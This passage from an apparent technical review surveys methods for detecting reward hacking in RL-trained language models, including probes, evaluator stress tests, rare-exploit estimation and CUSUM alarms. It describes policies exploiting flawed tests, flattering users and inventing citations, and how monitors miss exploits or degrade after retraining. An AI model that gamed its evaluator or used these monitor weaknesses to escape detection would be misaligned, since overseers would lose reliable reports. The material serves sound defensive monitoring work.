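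They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that often cheated after 360 steps of reinforcement learning with flawed tests. For individual tokens, the monitor's AUC was 0.995. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one that contained an exploit, along with 14 that the fixed rules had labelled honest. An AI judge had marked passages in ten of those 14 as exploit-related. One of the ten, for example, settled on a trick but ended before submitting any code.

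This is the most realistic of the activation tests because the policy learned the exploit through reinforcement learning, and the monitor was built before it did. But the test compared only the model before training with the model after 360 steps, so it doesn't show how soon the monitor would have detected the exploit. The supplied texts also described the same three kinds of exploit that the policy later used. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained another version without labels, and its internal states could distinguish mathematical reasoning from reasoning about the tests. They haven't evaluated it as a monitor, so neither version has been tested on a new kind of exploit.

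They also used the labelled monitor in training. The monitor still detected nearly all known exploits when training had used its scores only to adjust the reward, but not when training had directly pushed the policy's activations towards lower monitor scores. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise found that the direct method caused a larger shift in the pattern a probe reads than adjusting the reward did.

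Even a monitor that isn't used in training can degrade, because retraining changes the activations it reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals, then froze them and updated the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. Probes for private information degraded in 57% of all cases and those for refusals in 8%.

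None of Duan's probes detected reward hacking, but the range shows that one monitor still working after an update is weak evidence that another will. The information was usually still present but had shifted. Realigning the updated model's activations required no new labels and worked in all 111 cases where Duan tested it. An operator who relies on a probe should therefore test it on a fixed set of labelled examples after every round of retraining.

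Developers can also look through internal features without deciding beforehand what to detect. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a run in which an agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases. One feature tracked duplicate messages, an obvious way to collect those points. Researchers investigated and found that the agent had also begun to duplicate its diary entries, which earned nothing.

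Both habits grew late in training, and counts from simple text matching confirmed them. An unrewarded habit that resembles a rewarded one may therefore be a clue to an exploit elsewhere. As with OpenAI's goblins, an operator who looked only at behaviour that the evaluator rewards would miss how far the habit had spread. A person still had to look at what the feature represented to find the diary entries.

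### Testing what the policy knows about its evaluator

Beigi and colleagues looked for a change that comes before the exploit. They introduced the term "proxy reward internalization" for a policy's ability to tell how its evaluator differs from the real task. They measured this ability by checking whether the policy can tell that a program is wrong, predict that the tests will accept it anyway, and explain the trick that makes this possible.

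At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of programs, all of which passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked one question about each of the three parts, and two AI judges graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning signal was the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4. It crossed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking, although quality had already begun to fall.

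The component abilities rose earlier. The ability to recognise a wrong program crossed its threshold near step 27, the ability to predict the tests' verdict near step 47, and the ability to explain the trick near step 103. The first two crossed well before quality peaked near step 100. But a policy could also learn both through honest practice, since a good programmer knows when a program is wrong and what a test will accept. These two abilities would be useful alarms only if they stayed low in healthy runs.

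Probes for the same abilities crossed their thresholds slightly earlier, near steps 22, 43 and 96. An operator could have asked the policy questions at the time but could not have obtained the probe readings, because Beigi and colleagues built the probes from the policy's answers at step 200, after hacking was well established.

The combined signal adds predictive information to a direct count of exploits. Among 200 checkpoints before onset, those with few exploits (under 5% of outputs) but a high signal produced exploits in 37% of outputs 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already had exploits in 15–30% of outputs but a low signal reached only 25%. A low exploit count can therefore be misleading if the policy can already generate explanations of how to cheat.

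Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward changes, which is more relevant to repeated retraining. At about step 180, when 40% of outputs exploited the tests, they copied the policy and continued training it in several ways. When they blocked two of the three known tricks, the policy switched to the third. Its ability to explain that trick rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the trick did.

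After the switch to the complete tests, exploits fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the warning signal stayed near 0.73. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps of this clean training, sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An operator who fixes an evaluator and stops seeing exploits may therefore still have a policy that would quickly resume exploiting if a later refit reintroduced the flaw. The signal can warn of that risk, but it would also have kept an ordinary alarm on throughout the clean period.

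The questions are about programs that researchers already know are exploits, so this method can't reveal a new kind of exploit. All the results come from programming tasks with three deliberate flaws in the tests.

### Estimating exploits that are still rare

An exploit that appears once in 100,000 outputs is almost impossible to find by sampling, but training may still amplify it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with words that lead towards an exploit, let the model continue, and weight each resulting exploit by

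probability that the model would begin this way / probability that the source of the words would

Suppose the source begins with a certain sentence one time in ten, but the model would do so only one time in 100,000. Each exploit that follows that sentence counts as 0.0001 instead of 1. If half the continuations end in an exploit, this opening adds one in 200,000 to the estimated exploit rate.

The opening words have to be ones the model would be reasonably likely to write, or the weights become tiny. EleutherAI therefore took them from a "donor", a copy of the model that it had fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. When the donor reasoned about a problem, its first words tended to lead towards an exploit but were still fairly close to what the original model might write.

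The experiment used programming problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of some types and measured how often it used others. Fine-tuning on examples is easier to control than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't reproduce how a policy discovers an exploit for itself.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
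| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate was rising, and later it exceeded 100%, because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the result. An operator could not use these figures to show that an exploit was too rare to matter.

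EleutherAI's explanation is that it was looking for the wrong kind of exploit. Of the 56 exploits it sampled at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. These looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that exploited the tests. By checkpoint 44, the share without such words had fallen to 16.7%.

Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change when they showed programs that exploited the tests to their policy. It defended 82% of them as correct at step 40 but only 14% at step 200, when it usually acknowledged that they failed the task. A monitor that searches the reasoning for an admission of cheating is therefore likely to miss the earliest exploits, which matter most for early warning.

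The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit more than 10% of the time. The AUC was 0.90 with the earliest cutoff and 1.00 with the next. When Claude wrote the openings instead of a donor, the AUCs were 0.27 and 0.52, so the predictions depended heavily on the source of the openings.

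EleutherAI itself considers the task too easy. There were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. Distinguishing those models from one that had trained on exploits is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in a single reinforcement learning run. Only two of the 16 cases were exploits that failed to spread in the model trained to cheat.

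Direct sampling also showed the overall rate rising tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6. The estimates would be most useful for exploits that sampling can't yet find, such as the four types that did not appear until checkpoint 25. But the donor needs examples of an exploit to learn from, so someone must already have thought of that exploit.

### Predicting onset before training starts

*SimHack* simulates how exploits spread to try to predict whether a training plan is likely to end in exploitation, before a developer spends money on it. Its evidence comes from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In some runs the model could replace the tests with its own, and in others it could see example tests and write code that returned only the expected answers. The onset of exploitation was the first training step at which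 at least half the attempts were exploits.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. It draws a batch of simulated attempts, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from a few real runs. Reinforcing an exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others.

This lets us compare training plans. Suppose a policy exploits a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is an exploit is 28% with 16 attempts and 73% with 64. More attempts therefore make it more likely that the exploit is discovered and reinforced during training, and onset did come earlier in the real runs with more attempts.

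The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onsets under eight unseen plans for the larger one. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Repeated runs of the same plan varied so much that using five real runs to predict the next five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

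The researchers also used the simulator's predictions to choose four orderings of the training problems. When they trained with these orderings, exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier exploitation than many of the alternatives, perhaps because correct answers become rare in the later, harder part of training and no longer compete with exploits.

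In the runs with visible example tests, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at the start, and programs with the expected answers written into them were much rarer. The programs with written-in answers eventually dominated. An operator who audits only the most frequent faults could therefore overlook the one that training is about to amplify.

*SimHack* can't replace monitoring during a run. Its onset rule is far too late for a production alarm, because half the attempts are already exploits by then. The simulator assumes the new plan uses the same pool of problems and the evaluator has the same flaw. In a retraining loop, the evaluator changes with each refit, so the effects learned from earlier rounds may no longer apply.

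The simulator also needs earlier runs in which exploitation occurred and a detector labelled it. If a policy finds a trick that the detector misses, attempts that use it count as "other", or as correct if they pass the full tests, and the simulator can't predict that the trick will spread.

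## Comparing the signals on the same training runs

The results so far come from experiments with different models, exploits and definitions of onset, so a monitor that catches 90% of exploits in one experiment may be worse than a monitor that catches 70% in a harder experiment. To rank the signals, researchers have to measure several on the same training runs. Two studies from 2026 do this for language models trained against reward models or AI judges, and a few others compare smaller sets of signals.

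### Rewriting an output to test its score

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, introduced a test of why an evaluator scored an output highly. The test makes five versions that change the format but keep the content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. It makes five more that paraphrase the text or extract its key information but keep the format. The evaluator scores every version, and the test calculates

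- format change = original score − average score of the reformatted versions
- content change = original score − average score of the reworded versions
- G = format change / (format change + content change)

A high G means the score depends more on format than on content. Akter and colleagues flag outputs with a G above about 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave 8.1 out of 10 to a clear summary that people rated 7.9. Reformatting lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and rewording lowered it by 0.15, so G is 0.08/0.23, or 0.35, and the summary passes the test. In the other example, the judge gave 8.2 to a repetitive summary full of bullet points and headers, which people rated 5.1. Reformatting lowered the judge's score by 0.31, but rewording raised it by 0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or 1.63, although the paper says G always lies between 0 and 1.

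The test still flags this summary, but the formula can fail on a worse one. If rewording had raised the score by 0.40, G would be 0.31/(−0.09), or −3.4, and the test would pass an output whose score depended entirely on its format. Counting any negative change as zero fixes this.

The ratio can also be high when format hardly matters. Reworded versions must pass automatic checks that they keep the original's meaning, so a good judge should score them about the same as the original. If rewording lowers the score by 0.005 and reformatting lowers it by 0.02, G is 0.8 even though both drops are small. An operator should also require a minimum score change from reformatting before flagging an output.

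Akter and colleagues prove that when G exceeds 0.6, the judge overrates the output by at least 1.5 times the content change, minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for imperfect rewrites. In the bullet-point example, the content change is −0.12, so this minimum is negative and the theorem doesn't show that the judge overrated the output. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the test works.

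### Which detector scored highest

The experiments covered 32 conditions, which combined four tasks (summarisation, following instructions, safety and long answers with citations), two model sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), two training methods and two AI judges. The team sampled outputs at ten checkpoints in each condition. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs, and about 17% of the pairs contained an exploit.

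Each detector's F1 score comes from its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of exploits it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The top detector in the table below had a precision of 0.717 and a recall of 0.752, for an F1 score of 0.734. The counts are calculated from each method's precision and recall, assuming 205 of the 1,200 cases were exploits.

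| Detector | F1 | Exploits caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.534 | 112 | 103 |
| Probes | 0.651 | – | – |
| KL | 0.652 | 136 | 76 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.687 | 144 | 70 |
| Correlation tracking | 0.694 | 145 | 68 |
| Stress-test framework | 0.734 | 154 | 61 |

The paper gives the framework's overall F1 as 0.734 in some tables and 0.763 in others. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it and its precision and recall match the results for a single condition, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned summarisation with GPT-4 as judge. The average across the 32 conditions is 0.744. The framework ranks first with any of these figures, leading correlation tracking by 0.04 with the lowest and 0.07 with the highest. The 0.734 figure is the fairer one because the comparison tables use it.

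A more serious problem is that 0.734 is the score of the whole framework, which combines the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning. The score for "correlation tracking" is identical to the framework's score without the stress test, so that score may include the reasoning check. The comparison therefore shows that adding the stress test catches about nine more exploits with seven fewer false alarms. It doesn't show that an operator should choose the stress test over comparing scores with human grades.

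The middle of the ranking is also uncertain. Ensemble disagreement and correlation tracking differ by about one exploit and two false alarms, and the paper gives an uncertainty of 0.03 for the framework's own F1. A fuller table in the paper lists the ensemble result under "judge ensembling" and lists disagreement between judges separately, at 0.66. KL and correlation are measured over a set of outputs, so their scores also depend on how the team turned them into verdicts on single outputs. The low score for KL fits the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, which notes that over-optimisation occurs even under strict KL limits.

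The clearest result is that the detectors miss different exploits. Akter and colleagues built 150 cases of each of three exploits that don't depend on format, and compared the share of cases each detector caught.

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation tracking | Combined framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% |
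| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

A chatbot that flatters its users will usually pass the stress test, because it keeps flattering them when the format changes. Comparing the judge's scores with human grades catches most such cases, but misses about half of the exploits that depend on format. An operator who can run both checks therefore gains more from combining them than you would expect from the small difference in F1.

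F1 also depends on how common exploits are. In this comparison the framework caught 75% of exploits and wrongly flagged about 6% of the other outputs. If only 2% of outputs contained exploits, the same rates would give a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.32. Four out of five flags would be false early in an exploit's spread, when a warning is most useful.

### How early the alarm came

When the team trained summarisation models against a GPT-4 judge, the correlation between the judge's scores and human grades fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm came at checkpoint 4, after a drop of 0.15. With a Llama judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the alarm came at checkpoint 3, after a drop of 0.12. Across all conditions, the median lead time was three checkpoints, almost a third of a run.

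These alarms came from correlation tracking, so the lead time is evidence for comparing scores with human judgments, not for the stress test. The paper reports no lead times for probes, KL or ensemble disagreement, so the signals can't be ranked by how early they warn. Akter and colleagues measured lead time up to the point where people preferred the model's outputs less than half the time, but quality may have started to fall well before that.

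The monitoring procedure in the paper would have given less warning, because it reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them. If quality became noticeably worse at checkpoint 7, three checkpoints after the GPT-4 alarm, an alarm at checkpoint 6, the earliest possible, would have come only one checkpoint earlier. By the same reasoning, the procedure would have given no advance warning with the Llama judge.

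There may also be too few human grades. Reliably detecting a drop from 0.84 to 0.69 takes about 190 labels per checkpoint, but the 1,200 labelled pairs would provide fewer than four per checkpoint if spread evenly over all 320. Either the correlation curves use additional human grades or they are very imprecise. The procedure needs no human grades after calibration, but tracking correlation with human judgments does.

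All the judges stayed fixed during training. When a training loop refits its evaluator, Akter and colleagues suggest scoring the rewritten outputs with a frozen copy of that evaluator, but they haven't tested this.

### Classifying each change between checkpoints

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tracked individual prompts through the training of much smaller models, about the size of GPT-2. Each case compares a model's replies to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. A reward model provided the training score, and two AI judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, rated the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Each case is classed by how the reward model's score and the Claude judge's rating changed between the two checkpoints. The last column covers ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, which Abahana calls aggressive training.

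| Reward score | Judge's rating | Class | All cases | Aggressive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 | 30 |
| Same | Same | Conservative stagnation | 748 | 10 |
| Only one changes | Only one changes | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 | 126 |

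The classes distinguish reward hacking from a general collapse, where both scores fall, and from cases where the reward model misses an improvement. Another label, evaluator gaming, applies when the two judges' ratings move in opposite directions.

Aggressive training had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5% of cases, but the four classes in which both scores moved are almost the same size (26, 37, 27 and 30 cases). If the two scores had moved up and down at random, each class would have about 30 cases, and counts at least this uneven would occur nearly half the time. A single case labelled reward hacking may be noise, because each judge rated each reply only once and the rule counts a change of any size. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of cases labelled reward hacking across all settings fell from 127 to 86.

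### Predicting the next change

Abahana then tried to predict which cases would be reward hacking using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint: the reward score, both judges' ratings, the reward model's uncertainty, KL, length, diversity and repetition. The classifier was trained on a random 70% of the cases and tested on the rest. Its AUC was 0.821, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

As an alarm it was much less impressive. Reward hacking made up 6.6% of the test cases, and the model had a recall of 0.789 and a precision of 0.167. The share of cases it flagged is therefore

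0.066 × 0.789 / 0.167 = 0.31

In a test set of 576 cases, the model flagged about 180, including 30 of the 38 examples of reward hacking. Choosing 180 cases at random would have found about 12 of them. Abahana recommends using such a model to decide which prompts or checkpoints to examine more closely, and a precision of one in six may be acceptable for that.

The judge's earlier rating had the largest standardised weight, at 0.96. Length had a weight of 0.48 and one measure of word diversity had 0.45. The weights were negative for the earlier reward score (−0.43), KL (−0.28) and uncertainty (−0.16). Higher KL and uncertainty therefore slightly lowered the predicted risk, whereas an alarm based on either would go off when it rose. Because the measurements overlap, we can't infer causes from the signs of the weights.

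The model may be partly predicting the return of noisy scores to normal. The weights on the judge's rating and the reward score suggest this simpler explanation. By chance alone, an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low reward score by a higher one. A falling rating and a rising reward score together meet the definition of reward hacking.

It could also have learned to recognise the training setup, since none of the 512 cases from the reference settings, which did not use reinforcement learning, was reward hacking. Ranking all 1,920 cases only by the overall rate of reward hacking in their setting would give an AUC of about 0.75. The 0.821 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way because there were only 38 positive test cases, so the other measurements may have added little.

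The random split makes the test easier still, because the same 64 prompts and the same training runs appear in both parts of the data, and one case's final scores can be the next case's starting scores. A fairer test would be to predict reward hacking in a new run. No such result is available, so an operator shouldn't expect an AUC of 0.82 after the next retraining round.

### What averages can hide

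In 3 of the 12 settings, reward hacking was visible on some individual prompts but not in the average scores. In one run, the average reward and average rating both rose between steps 200 and 500, but on 9 of the 64 prompts the reward rose while the rating fell.

Averages can hide failures that concentrate on particular prompts, but noisy ratings would also produce some apparent concentration. Abahana reports repeated reward hacking on 38 prompts and concludes that failures concentrate on particular prompts. But if 127 cases were scattered at random over 64 prompts, with 30 chances each, about 38 prompts would still have two or more. The most affected prompt had five cases, and chance alone would produce about three prompts with at least that many.

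OpenAI's goblins are stronger evidence for breaking down the average, because most of them came from one little-used personality setting. An operator can look for such concentrations by keeping the results for each prompt and grouping them by topic, tool or setting. If one group looks worse, the operator can judge new replies to the same prompts to see whether the difference persists. This takes less work than auditing every prompt heavily and filters out most chance declines.

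Averages can also exaggerate a disagreement. The two judges' average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 comparisons between checkpoints, but their ratings of individual replies did so in only 75 of 1,920. Averages nearly always move slightly, so two of them can easily move in opposite directions. When Abahana ignored changes below 0.1, only one of the 14 disagreements remained.

The same study tested a penalty that subtracted a multiple of the reward model's uncertainty, estimated with dropout, from the reward. The rate of reward hacking under aggressive training fell from 14.5% to 11.3% with a multiple of 0.1 and to 10.9% with 0.5. The 95% interval for the first difference runs from a fall of 9.0 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, and for the second from a fall of 9.4 to a rise of 2.3. Both include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect. With the stronger penalty, both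 scores improved in 19 cases, down from 26.

### Narrower comparisons

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also compares ways of detecting exploits in a model's reasoning. Its method calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. It compresses this change into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and sorts the responses into two groups by how similar their fingerprints are. A language model then reads 16 examples from each group and decides which group is exploiting the reward.

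The team compared fingerprints with TRACE, which cuts reasoning short, and with a monitor that reads the reasoning, using several checkpoints from the same runs. On logic puzzles, the F1 scores were about 0.8 for fingerprints, 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the monitor. On programming, fingerprints and TRACE again scored about 0.8 and 0.6, but the monitor scored about 0.1. In mathematics, fingerprints detected exploits from the earliest checkpoints, before exploitation became dominant around step 20, while TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the monitor at most 0.43.

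The fingerprint method had an advantage because it used labelled examples and the other two methods did not. The comparison also focused on checkpoints where exploitation had already started. The method always splits responses into two groups, even for a healthy model, so its false-alarm rate depends on whether the language model correctly classifies both groups as not cheating. The results support using fingerprints to detect early exploitation, but don't show that fingerprints change before exploitation begins.

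The poor result for the reasoning monitor is more convincing because other teams found the same weakness, including TRACE's developers and Wang, Hao and colleagues. Beigi and colleagues compared the reasoning their coding model wrote while solving problems with its answers to direct questions about a program. About a third of the explanations of exploits in those answers were missing from the written reasoning.

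That coding experiment also comes closest to comparing how well two signals predict later exploitation. When a checkpoint had few exploits and a low score on the direct questions, 5% of the model's outputs contained exploits 20 steps later, compared with 63% when both measures were high. The rate fell in between when only one measure was high, so counting exploits and questioning the model each added information.

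*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which held-out evaluations, which test a model on data kept out of training, look much better than training loss at detecting reward hacking. A rule that stops a training job when its evaluation score falls twice in a row found 99.3% of the jobs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the others. A rule based on the training loss levelling off found 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7%. But the simulation largely assumes this result, because the researchers generated the curves so that, apart from noise, evaluation scores fell only in jobs with reward hacking, while the loss levelled off in both kinds. The evaluation rule also can't warn before quality falls, because it waits for two declines.

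A test on real training runs gives a better idea of what can happen without labels, although it doesn't involve reward hacking. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The pictures came from a generator with known settings, so Kakati could measure how accurately they could be recovered from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default configuration, this accuracy suddenly fell and never returned to its peak.

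Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, including the training loss and several measures of how varied the encoder's output was. After the decline began, eight consistently gave the damaged encoders better scores than the healthy ones. Kakati then tested every signal with three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combinations, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten training epochs of onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some healthy runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss typically reduced accuracy as much as keeping the last one.

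## Setting alarms, testing them and responding

The weekly assistant's operator could by now be following twenty signals, and in any round some of them will look unusual by chance. Suppose each signal sets off an alarm when it rises more than two standard deviations above its healthy average. A normally distributed signal does that in about 2.3% of healthy rounds. If all twenty are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

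1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ = 0.37

That means a false alarm in about 19 weeks of every year if the loop releases weekly, and nearly two a day if it releases every five hours. After a dozen false alarms, an operator will probably not investigate the next alarm carefully.

If the signals were independent, at least one alarm would go off in 37% of healthy rounds, and two or more in 7.5%. Signals that move together, as entropy and calibration often do, make the first figure lower and the second higher, so a second alarm from related signals is weaker evidence of a problem.

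### One main signal or several

Suppose the operator will accept a false alarm in 1% of healthy rounds. With a single signal, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations, and a real rise of two standard deviations has a 37% chance of setting off the alarm in each round. If the operator divides the 1% among twenty signals, each threshold is 3.29, and the same rise in one of them has only a 10% chance of setting off its alarm.

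The operator could instead combine signals by adding their deviations and dividing by the square root of the number of signals. If four independent signals each rise by one standard deviation, the combination rises by two. But if one rises by two and the others don't move, the combination rises by only one. Combining therefore helps detect exploits that disturb many signals but hides those that disturb only one, such as a stock phrase at the end of every reply.

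For the weekly assistant, the best main signal is the gap between the reward model's score and the blind audits, because it measures the failure directly. The operator might give it half of the 1% and divide the rest between two or three signals that are easy to collect and can catch failures it misses, such as the number of discarded training examples. Akter and colleagues found that different detectors miss different exploits, which supports using more than one. The remaining signals need no alarms, but they help the operator work out what has changed after an alarm.

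*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can mask a decline among particular patients. Checking each topic or user group separately can reveal such declines, but checking ten groups also creates ten chances of a false alarm, so each group needs a stricter threshold than the average does.

### Adding up small deviations

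A threshold treats each round separately, so ten slightly bad rounds in a row count for nothing. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. In each round the operator

1. subtracts the signal's healthy average and divides by its healthy standard deviation, to get the deviation z
2. subtracts 0.5 from z and adds the result to the running sum
3. sets the sum to zero if it has become negative
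4. raises an alarm if the sum is above 4.

Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero in healthy rounds. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best amount to subtract is half the shift the operator most wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The reset in step 3 stops a long run of good rounds from cancelling out later bad ones.

In this invented history, the assistant's signal shifts upwards by about one standard deviation in week 4.

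| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The alarm goes off in week 11, the eighth week of the shift. No single week reaches two standard deviations, so the simple threshold would not have triggered an alarm in any week.

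An approximation that Bourazas attributes to Siegmund gives the average number of rounds before an alarm:

rounds ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / (2a²)

where a is 0.5 minus the size of the shift, and x = 2a × (4 + 1.166). The next table compares the result with a single-round threshold of 2.75 standard deviations, which produces false alarms at about the same rate.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Rounds to alarm, CUSUM | Rounds to alarm, single-round threshold |
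|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 338 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 82 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A delay of eight rounds is two months with weekly retraining, or about 40 hours if each round takes five hours. Two months is a long time to leave an exploit in place. Adjusting the chart can't shorten the delay much without causing more false alarms, but more precise measurements can. If most of the variation between healthy rounds is sampling error, running four times as many audits halves the standard deviation. The same shift is then two standard deviations, and the delay with weekly retraining falls to about three weeks.

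Developers sometimes add extra rules to a threshold chart, such as an alarm after seven consecutive readings above the average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that these rules speed up detection but make false alarms much more frequent. Combining a CUSUM chart for small shifts with a high threshold for sudden large ones works better.

The chart has worked on a medical AI system, although not on a model that was exploiting its evaluator. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. From halfway through each simulated run, a filter on the images shifted the model's accuracy on healthy patients by about 1.6 standard deviations. With the settings used here, the chart took 3.1 days on average to detect the shift and gave a false alarm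 about every 285 days. In a separate simulation with slightly different settings, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations took 26.5 days to detect. The follow-up, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (2026), reports similar results and shows that the chart can also run on measurements that need no labels. These shifts were all sudden, whereas an exploit usually spreads over several rounds, so detection would probably take longer in a retraining loop.

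### When the baseline is uncertain or moving

The healthy average and standard deviation must be estimated from an initial healthy period, a requirement Prathapan and colleagues list as a limitation. The weekly assistant has eight cleared rounds, so its estimated average has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. If the true average is higher than the estimate by that amount, healthy rounds look slightly bad, and the time between false alarms drops from 338 rounds to about 48.

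Successive rounds also resemble each other, because each version usually starts from the last one. In Bourazas's example, a chart that should give a false alarm every 200 rounds gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring rounds is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each round from the previous one and chart the prediction errors. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but slows detection, because a lasting shift soon becomes part of the prediction. At that correlation, a shift of one standard deviation would take roughly 20 rounds to detect instead of eight.

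A harder problem is that the healthy value itself can change as new users arrive with different requests. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a solution for AI systems that read medical scans. The method uses data from a baseline period to estimate how often the AI should report each finding, given the patient's age and sex, and then adds up the differences between observed and expected results. The assistant's operator could adjust for conversation topic in the same way. If goodbyes normally end 3% of casual chats and 0.2% of coding conversations, the expected rate rises from 1.6% when traffic is evenly split to 2.4% when four-fifths of it is casual. That shift in traffic alone would explain an observed rise of the same size.

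Recalculating the baseline from the last eight rounds keeps it current, but can hide the slow drift that the chart is supposed to detect. Suppose an exploit raises a signal by 0.1 standard deviations every week. Each new reading will be only 0.45 standard deviations above the average of the previous eight, which is less than the 0.5 that the chart subtracts, so the sum will not tend to grow. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would come within about 14 weeks. The operator should therefore adjust the baseline for changes from outside the policy, such as a different mix of requests or a refitted reward model, but never for changes in the policy's own behaviour.

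### Tests that allow for repeated checking

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm in any loop that runs long enough. Before a disruptive step such as a rollback, an operator may want a stronger guarantee. An ordinary significance test doesn't provide one, because its error rate applies to a single check. An operator who repeats a 5% test every week on the accumulating data has much more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among all future checks keeps the overall chance within 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much the data in successive checks overlap.

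Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence bounds that hold at every check simultaneously. Their method also ignores changes that do no harm. For the weekly assistant it would work like this:

1. Auditors grade 1,000 replies from a trusted version and fail 20% of them. Allowing for sampling error, the true failure rate is at most about 22.5%.
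2. The operator decides to tolerate an increase of five percentage points, which puts the limit at 27.5%.
3. After each round, the operator recalculates a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began.
4. When the lower bound passes 27.5%, the alarm goes off.

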